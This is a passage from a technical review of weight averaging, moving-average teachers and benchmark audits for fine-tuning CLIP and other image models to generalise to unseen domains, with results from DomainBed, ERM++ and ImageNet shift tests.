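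The transfer test by Morales-Brotons and colleagues is closer to the fine-tuning problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 57.78% with the EMA's features and 52.77% with the student's. In three other pairings of training and test datasets, the same kind of EMA gained between 2.4 and 4.5 points. However, the EMA came from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, whereas the student trained to the end of the schedule. Some of the five-point gain may therefore be due to early stopping, which they regard as a form of regularisation.

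The same study has evidence on the variance theory. Two CIFAR-100 students that differed only in their random seeds disagreed on 18.8% of the test images, and two EMAs disagreed on 11.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the disagreement fell from 29.4% to 15.3%. Averaging thus made the results depend less on chance, although early stopping may again have contributed and the test images resembled the training data.

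Averaging also helped when many labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the training images, the EMA reached 65.2% accuracy, about ten points more than the best student. It did so at a high learning rate, before the student began to memorise the wrong labels.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues reset the student to the EMA's weights at intervals, which brought no benefit because the noisy updates soon moved the student away again. Moving the student to a better point nearby is therefore not enough to improve the rest of training. The result does not rule out a benefit from GESTUR's pull, which acts at every step.

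They also found a limit on the decay. Many image networks, including ResNet-50, use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations with stored means and spreads. When the average covers many training steps, the stored values no longer match the averaged weights, and accuracy can collapse. Recomputing them from the training data restores accuracy, and very long averages then work best. Doing this at every step takes too much computation for a teacher that supplies targets during training, so its decay may have to be lower. Transformers, such as the image network in the CLIP experiments here, avoid the problem because they do not use batch normalisation.

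None of these networks started from broad pre-training, so the study cannot show whether averaging preserves pre-trained knowledge. The experiments also covered only image classification.

Shu and colleagues compared averaging methods for fine-tuning CLIP. Their method, CLIPood, changes the loss and uses the Beta average, but in one experiment they kept the new loss and changed only the averaging. The DomainNet column in the table shows results on unseen domains. For the ImageNet column, they trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half.

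| Averaging used with CLIPood's loss | DomainNet, unseen domains (%) | ImageNet, unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 62.3 | 68.7 |
| Interpolation with θ0 | 62.7 | 69.9 |
| Beta average | 63.5 | 70.3 |

The ranking is consistent. SWAD, which leaves out θ0 and the early steps, comes last, behind the methods that give the early part of the run some weight. But the differences are small, at most 1.6 points.

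They also compared the Beta average with an EMA and with equal weights, again on ImageNet with half of the classes missing. They report that the EMA could do worse than equal weights because it concentrates on the end of the run, and that the Beta average gave the best balance between familiar and new classes. They show this only in a chart and do not discuss the EMA's decay, so the result is hard to judge. An EMA with a short memory would probably lose, but one whose decay suited the length of the run might not. The test also covers only missing classes, so it gives little evidence about a missing style of picture.

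The shape of the Beta weights made little difference. On DomainNet, accuracy was 63.0% with β = 0.1, 63.7% with 0.3, 63.5% with 0.5 and 0.7, and 63.1% with 0.9, which is close to equal weights. Giving extra weight to both ends of the run therefore added about half a point. Plain fine-tuning scored 59.9%, so most of CLIPood's 3.6-point advantage comes from something else.

The special margin in its loss is not that source either, because shrinking it almost to nothing still left 62.9%. The remaining candidates are some form of averaging and the use of frozen class captions as the classifier. Shu and colleagues also tested the margin and the average separately on DomainNet, and each helped without the other.

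### Teachers that come with a new loss

Adding a teacher that supplies training targets also adds a term to the loss, so an improvement could come from the moving average or simply from having softer targets. The CaRot ablations have this problem. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and switched parts of the method on and off. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five test sets with distribution shift.

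| Main loss | Nothing added | Orthogonality term | Self-distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 57.50 | 59.10 | 60.73 | 60.11 |
| Contrastive loss | 59.40 | 59.51 | 62.28 | 62.55 |

Self-distillation from the EMA teacher produced most of the gain, raising accuracy by 3.2 points with the ordinary loss and 2.9 with the contrastive one. The orthogonality term was less dependable, raising accuracy by 1.6 points when added alone to the ordinary loss but lowering it by 0.6 when self-distillation was already present. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images stayed between 81.5% and 83.1% in all of these experiments.

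The effect on calibration was larger. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Self-distillation with the contrastive loss reduced this error under distribution shift from 0.184 to 0.077. The orthogonality term alone left it almost unchanged at 0.180.

These arms show that distillation from this teacher helps, but not that the teacher has to move, because no arm uses a frozen CLIP to supply the targets and none keeps the same teacher only as an average that does not train the student. Either arm would have been fairly easy to add.

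Oh and colleagues also varied the weight of the self-distillation term. Accuracy under shift rose from 59.5% with no distillation to 61.4% at a weight of 0.5, 62.2% at 1.0 and 62.6% at 1.5, then levelled off. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images peaked at 83.2% at a weight of 1.0 and fell to 82.7% at 2.0. As with GESTUR's λ, a stronger constraint protects accuracy under shift up to a point, then starts to interfere with the task. The weight of the orthogonality term hardly affected accuracy under shift, which stayed between 62.3% and 62.6%.

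In a smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues, the orthogonality term helped more than distillation, reversing their order of importance. They trained 111 small networks on synthetic data with a built-in shift, using the orthogonality term, distillation, both or neither. The best squared error under shift was 0.258 with neither, 0.217 with distillation, 0.193 with the orthogonality term and 0.188 with both. The distillation targets came from a separate, already trained network rather than an EMA, so the experiment supports the theory behind CaRot more than it supports the moving teacher.

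TRACER's coloured-digit test (2026), described earlier, comes closer to isolating the teacher's effect, because Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared a fixed teacher and a moving one in the same role on the same small model. All the methods learned the coloured task, but only the models with a teacher kept nearly all their accuracy on the original digits.

Most of the benefit came from having a teacher, and letting the teacher move added the last 1.7 points. The moving teacher was a weighted average of the kind used in TRACER. The test did not compare it with an EMA, so it cannot show that the Beta weights matter.

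On ImageNet, the gap between fixed and moving teachers looks much larger. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report 59.6% for a fixed θ0 teacher and 65.5% for TRACER, averaged over four shifted test sets, and they present this as isolating the contribution of the moving teacher. That is doubtful, because TRACER's loss has four distillation terms:

- matching the student's features to the teacher's;
- matching the pattern of similarities within a batch;
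- aligning the student's features for one kind of input, image or text, with the teacher's for the other;
- matching the scores that link images to texts.

The fixed-teacher row is named after the standard distillation method, which has a single loss term. Unless the two rows use the same four loss terms, the 5.9-point difference between them reflects both a change of teacher and a change of loss.

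TRACER's ablation of these terms shows that the choice of loss matters. Matching features and matching similarity patterns were the strongest terms when used alone, and all four together gave the best overall result. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also varied the total weight of distillation from 0.1 to 10. Values of about 1 to 2 gave the best compromise between ordinary and shifted images, while higher values improved calibration but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Oh and colleagues found something similar for CaRot.

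Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared each layer of the fine-tuned models with the pre-trained model using centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. After plain fine-tuning, the score fell in the deeper half of CLIP's image network. With TRACER it stayed above 0.97 in every layer. They tested only these two methods, so the result shows that the complete method keeps the features close to the pre-trained ones, but any strong enough penalty might do the same.

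Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also directly measured the gap between teacher and student, which the theory of the fading pull depends on, by tracking the KL divergence between their outputs during fine-tuning on ImageNet. The divergence shrank steadily with an EMA teacher but stayed higher and more stable with the Beta-weighted teacher, whose predictions were also less confident.

The curves confirm the calculation that the Beta average leaves a larger gap, but they are weaker evidence against EMA teachers in general. The collapse of CaRot's teacher when it is updated at every step is also weak evidence against them, because the teacher's low decay already explains it. A larger gap is not a benefit in itself, as GESTUR's results with a strong pull on TerraIncognita show. TRACER's better accuracy under distribution shift gives limited support to the view that a small gap means the teacher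 has little influence, over Furuta and Sato's view that it signals a flat region. The support is limited because the two methods also differ in their losses.

Two of TRACER's sweeps change the teacher but not the loss. In one, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues updated the teacher at intervals from every step to every 2,500 steps, and accuracy under shift stayed between about 64.0% and 64.2%. This is unsurprising because the Beta average weights each version of the model by its position in the run, so ten evenly spaced versions from 25,000 steps give nearly the same mean as all of them.

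An EMA can be nearly as stable if the developer adjusts its decay to the update interval. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated their EMAs every 16 steps, with decays chosen for that interval, and found no difference from updating at every step. TRACER's advantage here is convenience, since nobody has to retune the decay when the schedule changes.

In the other sweep, they varied the shape of the Beta weights and found that a U shape with β = 0.5 worked best. This agrees with CLIPood's results, although its best value was 0.3 and the differences were small. Testing an EMA teacher trained with TRACER's four distillation terms and a decay of about 0.9998, which averages over enough steps for a run of 25,000, would settle the matter. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues do not include this comparison in their four kinds of ablation.

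## Leave-one-domain-out benchmarks and the audits of them

Most of the scores on unseen domains in the ablation experiments come from DomainBed, a testing procedure that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released in 2020. At the time, researchers had no common rules for networks, data splits and tuning, so published scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Plain fine-tuning, once tuned with equal care, beat most of the methods meant to replace it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation, not to better algorithms. DomainBed became the standard test, and several groups have since audited it.

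### The DomainBed protocol

Researchers who start from a pre-trained model mostly use five datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives these sizes for them.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four collections of photographs |
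| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | Automatic wildlife cameras in four places |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |

The test holds out one domain at a time:

1. Set one domain aside as the unseen domain.
2. Split each of the other domains, the source domains, into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
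3. Train the model with several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the one with the best accuracy on the validation images. The unseen domain plays no part in this choice.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the unseen domain.
5. Repeat with every other domain held out, average over the domains of each dataset, and then average over the datasets.

The five datasets have 22 domains in total. The full protocol tries 20 random settings for each held-out domain with each of three random seeds, so testing one method takes 22 × 20 × 3 = 1,320 training runs. Few groups do that many. Lew and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, but with CLIP and SWAG they searched only over the four values of λ.

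The final average weights each dataset equally, so VLCS, with five classes, counts as much as DomainNet, which has 55 times as many images.

### Scores with three pre-trained models

The 2023 comparison by Lew and colleagues includes MIRO (2022), which shares several authors with SWAD. MIRO keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained network and passes every training image through both that copy and the student. One term in the loss raises the mutual information between the two networks' features, which is how much one set reveals about the other. The student can change its features, but the loss rises if they lose information that the frozen network's features contain. MIRO is therefore a form of output matching with a fixed anchor, applied to features instead of final answers.

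The simple moving average (SMA) of Devansh Arpit and colleagues, also from 2022, does not change how the student is trained. The final model is the equally weighted mean of the student's weights from every step after a short initial period. SWAD averages in the same way but uses the validation loss to decide where to start and stop.

The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains over all five datasets, in percent.

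| Method | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | CLIP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 64.2 | 61.1 | 68.0 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| SMA | 66.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| GESTUR | 67.4 | 75.5 | 76.9 |

GESTUR has the highest average in every column. Its lead over the next method is 0.5 points with ResNet-50, 1.8 with CLIP and 1.3 with SWAG. The gap between the best and worst methods is 14.4 points with CLIP, compared with 3.2 with ResNet-50. MIRO, which uses a fixed anchor, beats both averaging methods with CLIP and loses to both with ResNet-50. This fits the finding from GESTUR's ablations that holding on to θ0 helps only when θ0 is strong.

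GESTUR's lead is less uniform than Lew and colleagues suggest. They write that it is best on every dataset except DomainNet with ResNet-50, and on every dataset with the two larger models. But in their own scores, SWAD is 0.1 points ahead on PACS with ResNet-50, and MIRO is 0.5 points ahead on PACS with SWAG. They also leave out two stronger ResNet-50 results from 2022, which Teterwak and colleagues list in *ERM++*. DiWA, Ramé and colleagues' method of averaging separate runs, reached 68.0%, and MIRO combined with SWAD's averaging reached 68.1%.

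### PACS and TerraIncognita

Averaging accuracy over five datasets hides the difference between PACS and TerraIncognita. CLIP already classifies the pictures in PACS well, so fine-tuning can add almost nothing and may do a lot of damage. It does badly on TerraIncognita's wildlife pictures, which include dark night-time images with the animal in a corner, so it needs fine-tuning there. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models on both datasets, in percent. The last row is the gentler fine-tuning by Shu and colleagues, which uses the class captions as the last layer, and the other rows are from Lew and colleagues.

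| Model | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 96.8 | 31.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning with a new last layer | 83.4 | 35.3 |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.5 | 94.5 | 47.5 |
| GESTUR | 96.0 | 55.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning with captions as the last layer | 96.1 | 60.9 |

GESTUR loses 0.8 points on PACS and gains 24.4 on TerraIncognita. Interpolation loses more on PACS and gains less on TerraIncognita. It always gives θ0 half the weight, which is too little for PACS and too much for TerraIncognita, and a user who doesn't know the unseen domain can't adjust that share to suit it. On VLCS, however, interpolation beats GESTUR by 1.1 points.

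Lew and colleagues suggest that CLIP fails on TerraIncognita because of its captions. They averaged 80 caption templates, including "a sketch of a {}", which suits PACS, and "a plastic {}", which is useless for wildlife. Their linear probe supports part of this explanation. A new last layer, trained on CLIP's unchanged features using pictures from the test location, reached 83.4%, which suggests that the main problem is how well the features match the captions.

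In the last row of the table, plain fine-tuning without a teacher, using a small learning rate and a sensible last layer, matches GESTUR on PACS and beats it by 5.2 points on TerraIncognita. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning must trade performance on one dataset for performance on the other.

### A better baseline

*ERM++* (2023) also examines how much of a method's gain would remain against a stronger baseline. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for plain fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues started from the DomainBed baseline with ResNet-50 and added ordinary improvements one at a time. The table shows the average accuracy on unseen domains across the five datasets.

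| Steps so far | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7 |
| + equally weighted average of the student's weights | 66.0 |
| + retraining on the validation images as well | 66.5 |
| + training the new last layer first | 67.3 |
| + automatic choice of training length and learning rate | 67.6 |
| + better starting weights, also from ImageNet | 68.9 |

Weight averaging makes the largest single contribution. With the standard starting weights, the tuned baseline reaches 67.6% without a pull or λ, slightly above GESTUR's 67.4%. With the better starting weights, it reaches 68.9%, above every earlier method in the comparison.

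The more elaborate methods add less to ERM++ than to the old baseline. MIRO's gain falls from 1.7 points to 0.5, and DiWA's falls from 3.8 to 0.4. Their gains overlap with those from better tuning and plain weight averaging.

The results are similar for larger networks, though the comparison is less clean. ERM++ reaches 78.6% with a vision transformer, but that model starts from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without text. Starting from CLIP, as GESTUR does, ERM++ scores 76.9%, 1.4 points more than GESTUR. For transformers, ERM++ also trains only the attention layers, which is another way of keeping a model near θ0. This raised the DINOv2 score from 77.0% to 78.6%.

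The choice of starting weights affects accuracy on unseen domains more than most of the methods do. Four ResNet-50 models pre-trained on ImageNet had average accuracies on unseen domains ranging from 62.3% to 68.4%. The worst had the second-highest accuracy on ImageNet, 80.4%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing starting weights.

ERM++ has some advantages that competing methods lacked. Its ResNet-50 runs can last up to four times as long as the DomainBed limit, although a version with fewer steps still scored 68.4%. It also trains on the validation images after using them to set the length of training. Teterwak and colleagues defend this by arguing that any data used for tuning is already training information. Without training on the validation images, ERM++ scores 67.7%, still slightly above GESTUR but now below the best combination from 2022.

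### Averaging one model's steps or several specialists

Ramé and colleagues found that averaging models from separate runs works better than averaging models from different steps of one run, because the errors of separate runs vary more. By that reasoning, averaging specialists, each trained on one source domain, should work better still. Teterwak and colleagues tried this on DomainNet by training one model on all the source domains, continuing to train a separate copy on each domain, and averaging the copies.

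| Method on DomainNet | Average accuracy on unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.1 |
| Average of the domain specialists | 46.1 |
| Average of one model's steps | 48.0 |

The specialists helped, but less than a plain average along one run. They were the best of the three only on infographics, and on sketches they did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning (51.3% against 52.0%). Teterwak and colleagues suspect that each domain has too little data to train a good specialist. The result is compatible with the variance theory, because a model that sees only clip art makes larger systematic errors on photographs, and averaging doesn't remove them. The paper's main text gives the training length as 28,000 steps for each stage, but the appendix gives 15,000 followed by 1,500, so it's hard to know how specialised the specialists were.

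Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their method, HAM, fine-tunes a separate copy of CLIP's image network for each source domain and merges the copies at the end. They report the best results on the five datasets at that time. To address the shortage of data, each copy also trains on images from the other domains if its confidence on them is higher than its average confidence on its own batch. A penalty keeps the copies' weights moving in similar directions so that their changes don't cancel when merged. HAM also averages earlier versions of each copy and trims redundant changes before merging.

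HAM's copies are therefore only partly specialists, and the method also averages along each run. It works around the likely cause of the ERM++ result rather than contradicting it.

### Leakage from pre-training

DomainBed counts a domain as unseen if it was absent from fine-tuning, even if it appeared in the pre-training data. Teterwak and colleagues looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images that resembles CLIP's private training data. They took 200 random images from each dataset, found the nearest match to each in LAION and compared the pairs by eye. About 9% of the sampled PACS images, 8% of OfficeHome and 7.5% of DomainNet had a near-exact copy in LAION. They found none for VLCS or TerraIncognita.

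They also tested two kinds of image that rarely appear on the web, satellite pictures and microscope slides of tissue with and without tumours. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 19.7% and 55.3% respectively. After ERM++ fine-tuning it reached 48.2% on the satellite pictures, about the same as a ResNet-50 pre-trained only on ImageNet (48.1%). On PACS, the fine-tuned CLIP scored 96.2% and the ResNet-50 scored 89.8%. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet pre-training depends heavily on how much the test images resemble those on the web. That resemblance is not the whole explanation, because DINOv2 scored 54.8% on the satellite pictures.

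Yu and colleagues looked for leakage from ImageNet pre-training. They reasoned that if training only the last layer does as well as full fine-tuning, the accuracy comes mostly from pre-training. On OfficeHome, last-layer training did better, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, the two methods were level at about 97.5% with photographs held out, but with sketches held out, last-layer training reached only 45.9%, against 77.1% for full fine-tuning.

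Yu and colleagues found that last-layer training mostly did best on the domains closest to ImageNet, which consists of photographs. They measured closeness with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is smaller when they are alike. The distance to ImageNet was 57 for OfficeHome's photographs and 210 for the sketches in PACS.

Training only the last layer no longer beat full fine-tuning when pre-training had used no class labels. With MoCo-v2, which learns from ImageNet's images alone, full fine-tuning reached 57.3% accuracy on OfficeHome, compared with 43.4% for last-layer training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the labels are a main source of leakage and recommend starting from models pre-trained without them.

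The word "leakage" is disputable here. Feature distortion predicts the same pattern, since last-layer training should win wherever the pre-trained features are already good. The experiment shows where the accuracy comes from, but whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Yu and colleagues accept this, and write that someone who only wants the best accuracy in a new domain should use the strongest pre-trained weights available. Leakage matters for comparing methods, because a method can rank higher by using θ0 well without learning anything general from the source domains.

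A more radical solution is to pre-train on data that cannot overlap with any test set. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, where they segment medical scans with the help of a network trained entirely on synthetic images. This is hardly possible for photographs at CLIP's scale.

### Leakage from the test domain

Yu and colleagues also measured the gain from choosing settings on the unseen domain instead of the validation images. On DomainNet, it was 0.8 points for one group of held-out domains and 0.1 for another. On NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by background and conditions, it was 1.3 and 0.5 points. GESTUR's lead over SWAD with ResNet-50 is 0.5 points, so a gain of this size could reverse close rankings. DomainBed forbids the practice, but a researcher can still narrow the range of settings beforehand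 with the test results in mind. Testing each trained model on three unseen domains at once cut the gain by 35% to 79%, because a setting that suits one domain rarely suits all three.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, takes the objection to its logical conclusion and calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory. Once a researcher has scored a model on a domain, that domain has informed the research, and the field has scored models on the same sketch and cartoon domains for years.

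After these two audits, Yu and colleagues retested ten methods with label-free pre-training and, for the larger datasets, two unseen domains at a time. They replaced TerraIncognita with NICO++ because TerraIncognita's results fluctuate too much. SWAD stayed first every time, but several other methods changed rank. Fishr, which aligns gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth, while RSC, which hides the strongest features during training, rose from seventh to second.

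| Starting weights | Plain fine-tuning (%) | SWAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels | 71.8 | 73.8 |

SWAD also came first when Yu and colleagues trained networks from random weights on DomainNet and NICO++. Those networks had no pre-trained weights to preserve, so this is the best evidence in the audits that weight averaging helps on unseen domains for reasons other than preserving a leaky θ0. The ten methods did not include MIRO, GESTUR or any other method that pulls towards pre-trained weights, so those methods have yet to be tested this way.

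### A controlled case from blood-cell images

Leakage is hard to prove because nobody can rerun CLIP's pre-training without the test images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) came closer to proving it, for images of blood cells, by adding the exposure deliberately. Sharma and Tapadiva trained classifiers for five types of white blood cell on top of 15 frozen image networks. They used one dataset for training and tested on three others, made with different microscopes in different laboratories. All 15 networks had a macro-F1 of 0.98 or more on new images from the first dataset. F1 combines the share of a type's cells that the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and macro-F1 is the mean over the types. On the other datasets the scores fell by 34% to 72%.

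For the controlled experiment, they took DINOv2, which had no special training on blood cells, and fine-tuned it on labelled images from one of the test datasets. They then froze it, trained a new classifier on the original source images and tested that on all three. The table gives the change in macro-F1 compared with DINOv2 before this fine-tuning.

| Exposed to | Tested on Matek | Tested on MLL23 | Tested on Raabin |
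|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | +0.317 | +0.189 | +0.325 |
| MLL23 | +0.278 | +0.246 | +0.198 |
| Raabin | +0.101 | +0.061 | +0.321 |

Every kind of exposure helped on every dataset, since the network learned something about blood cells in general. But Matek and MLL23 gained most when the network had already seen images from the same source. Same-source exposure gave a larger gain than the average of the other two exposures, by 0.128 for Matek, 0.121 for MLL23 and 0.059 for Raabin. In the run with Matek exposure, accuracy on the original source images fell only from 0.987 to 0.982, so a tester who didn't know about the exposure would have seen a normal network that was unusually robust to a new microscope.

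The experiment shows that exposure can inflate apparent robustness, but not that it has done so in any published network. The exposure was supervised fine-tuning on the same five cell types, which is far stronger than including a few copies among 400 million images. Sharma and Tapadiva also checked DinoBloom, a network pre-trained on blood cells, including all three test datasets, and found no clear sign of inflation. DinoBloom's largest version was the best of the 15 on the source images but only tenth on MLL23, even though its pre-training data included MLL23. Differences in difficulty between the datasets may mask an effect of exposure, and the study can't separate the two.

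### How well pre-training covered each image

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of predicting which test images a fine-tuned model will get right. An image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly, which suggests that near-copies are a crude measure of what a model already knows. The second predictor was the alignment score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its correct caption before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models were close to perfect on images with high alignment scores and sometimes close to zero on those with low scores.

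They used this score to split the five datasets. Images below 0.15 often had wrong labels, and images above 0.4 often had the class name written in the picture, so they discarded both. They called images from 0.15 to 0.21 poorly covered and those from 0.21 to 0.4 well covered, and they admit that the 0.21 cutoff is partly a matter of judgement. They then trained each method on the complete source domains, starting from an open copy of CLIP, and scored the poorly covered and well covered images separately. The last column gives the usual score on the unsplit data.

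| Model | Well covered (%) | Poorly covered (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| SMA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with SMA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Model trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

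Plain fine-tuning scores 7.9 points below untouched CLIP on the well-covered images and only 1.1 points below on the others. Most of the damage from fine-tuning is thus to what CLIP had already learned, as the feature-distortion account predicts. MIRO improves on plain fine-tuning by more than SMA does on the well-covered images (10.6 points against 8.7) and by slightly less on the poorly covered ones (5.4 against 6.0). Combining them does better than either alone on both groups, so a fixed anchor and an average are at least partly complementary. The differences among MIRO, SMA and their combination are small, though, and the table gives no margins of error.

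Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pre-training and fail to learn new features that generalise. Their results support a weaker claim. CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower on poorly covered images than on well-covered ones, but even the model trained on the test domain scores 15.2 points lower. Over half of CLIPood's gap may therefore arise because the poorly covered images are harder, with small objects or cluttered scenes. CLIPood also beats CLIP without fine-tuning by 9 points on these images, so it learned something useful from the source domains.

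TerraIncognita fits their stronger conclusion best. On its poorly covered images, CLIP without fine-tuning scores 4.5%, the best method 24.9%, and a model trained on the test location 83.2%.

The audit did not include GESTUR, but Lew and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the method "heavily relies on the capability of pre-trained models", and they leave domains that pre-training did not cover to future work.

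Defenders of these methods can still argue that users care about accuracy, whatever its source. If pre-training covered the domain in which the model will work, fine-tuning should preserve that knowledge. Teterwak and colleagues partly agree, but they expect that pre-training will always fall short on some specialised kinds of data, where a method that only preserves pre-trained knowledge helps little.

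### Scores since 2025

The best published averages with CLIP are now close to 80%, and the gains have become small. The table shows the five-dataset scores that Gan and Wei (2026) collected in *SHED* for CLIP models of the same size as GESTUR's, and adds GESTUR's own score.

| Method | Year | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 2021 | 70.2 |
| MIRO | 2022 | 73.7 |
| GESTUR | 2023 | 75.5 |
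| Plain fine-tuning with captions as the last layer | 2023 | 76.7 |
| CLIPood | 2023 | 78.6 |
| CLIPCEIL | 2024 | 79.1 |
| Diverse Text Prompts | 2025 | 79.2 |
| SHED | 2026 | 79.4 |

The plain fine-tuning row has the same scores that Shu and colleagues published. This baseline beats GESTUR by 1.2 points and MIRO by 3.0, although both had looked like large advances over the older baseline of 61.1%. The best average rose by 0.8 points in the three years after CLIPood.

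Before training, SHED computes the average CLIP image embedding of each source domain, which mostly captures the domain's style, and subtracts it from every image embedding in that domain. It treats the captions similarly, then matches the image remainders to the caption remainders. A penalty keeps the image embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, so θ0 serves as a fixed anchor instead of a moving teacher. On DomainNet, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.4%, and removing the style subtraction lowered it to 63.0%.

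TerraIncognita is still the hardest of the five apart from DomainNet. SHED reaches 62.5% and Diverse Text Prompts 63.3%, both below the 67.4% that ERM++ with DINOv2 reached in 2023. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, a 2025 survey, found that fine-tuning the whole network does clearly better on such data than adding a small trainable part to a frozen CLIP. On easy datasets, where CLIP already does well, adding a small part does slightly better. The survey takes scores of around 60% under large shifts as a sign that much remains to be done.

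A method's ranking can depend heavily on which competitors it is compared with. *PAPT++* (2026), which trains on synthetic images designed to be difficult for the current classifier, reports the best ResNet-50 averages among the methods it compares on TerraIncognita (55.2%), OfficeHome (72.4%) and VLCS (81.5%). These are 3.9, 1.3 and 1.4 points above GESTUR's ResNet-50 scores. But ERM++ had reached 74.7% on OfficeHome three years earlier, or 72.6% with the standard starting weights.

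Some researchers now doubt that these datasets can still distinguish between strong models. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that they have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP, and adds a new benchmark drawn from ImageNet. The problem is worst on PACS, where CLIP without fine-tuning, GESTUR, plain fine-tuning with captions and SHED all score between 96% and 98%. SHED misclassifies 2.4% of the images, or about 240.

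## ImageNet fine-tuning experiments with CLIP

In a second standard test, which avoids the small datasets of DomainBed, researchers fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and then test it on five other datasets that show the same kinds of objects. ImageNet-V2 (new photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch came up earlier. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

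The usual summary score is the mean accuracy over these sets, but ImageNet-V2 makes it misleading. Almost any fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 adds 10 to 13 points on ImageNet-V2, because its pictures are very similar to the training data. A fine-tuned model can therefore have a higher mean than the original CLIP while doing worse on paintings and sketches. Some tables below also give the mean without ImageNet-V2, calculated from the published scores.

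### Interpolation, soups and Model Stock

The early methods all average models after training. Weight interpolation, which Wortsman and colleagues published in 2021 as WiSE-FT, averages the pre-trained weights θ0 with the fine-tuned weights. It improved accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points.

The default mixing share, α = 0.5, has worked well in many settings, with exceptions. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a middle value was not near-optimal for its own method, which trains on partly masked images. It suggests that the fine-tuned weights had left the low-error region that θ0 shares with most fine-tuned models. The paper instead tried a WiSE-FT model with α = 0.5 as a fixed teacher whose outputs guided the fine-tuning.

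Interpolation also needs a useful θ0. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that CLIP without fine-tuning scores 50.5% on familiar data and 51.6% under shift on Camelyon, a set of tissue slides with and without tumours, which is chance level for two classes. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on three tasks. The table gives accuracy under shift for the two DomainNet rows and an F1 score under shift for iWildCam, a collection of wildlife pictures whose test cameras are absent from training.

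| Fine-tuned on | CLIP without fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Interpolation, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet photographs | 65.8 | 60.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet sketches | 72.8 | 62.4 | 75.2 |
| iWildCam | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Interpolation beats both of its ingredients on DomainNet. On iWildCam, where CLIP starts out almost useless, it throws away part of what fine-tuning learned.

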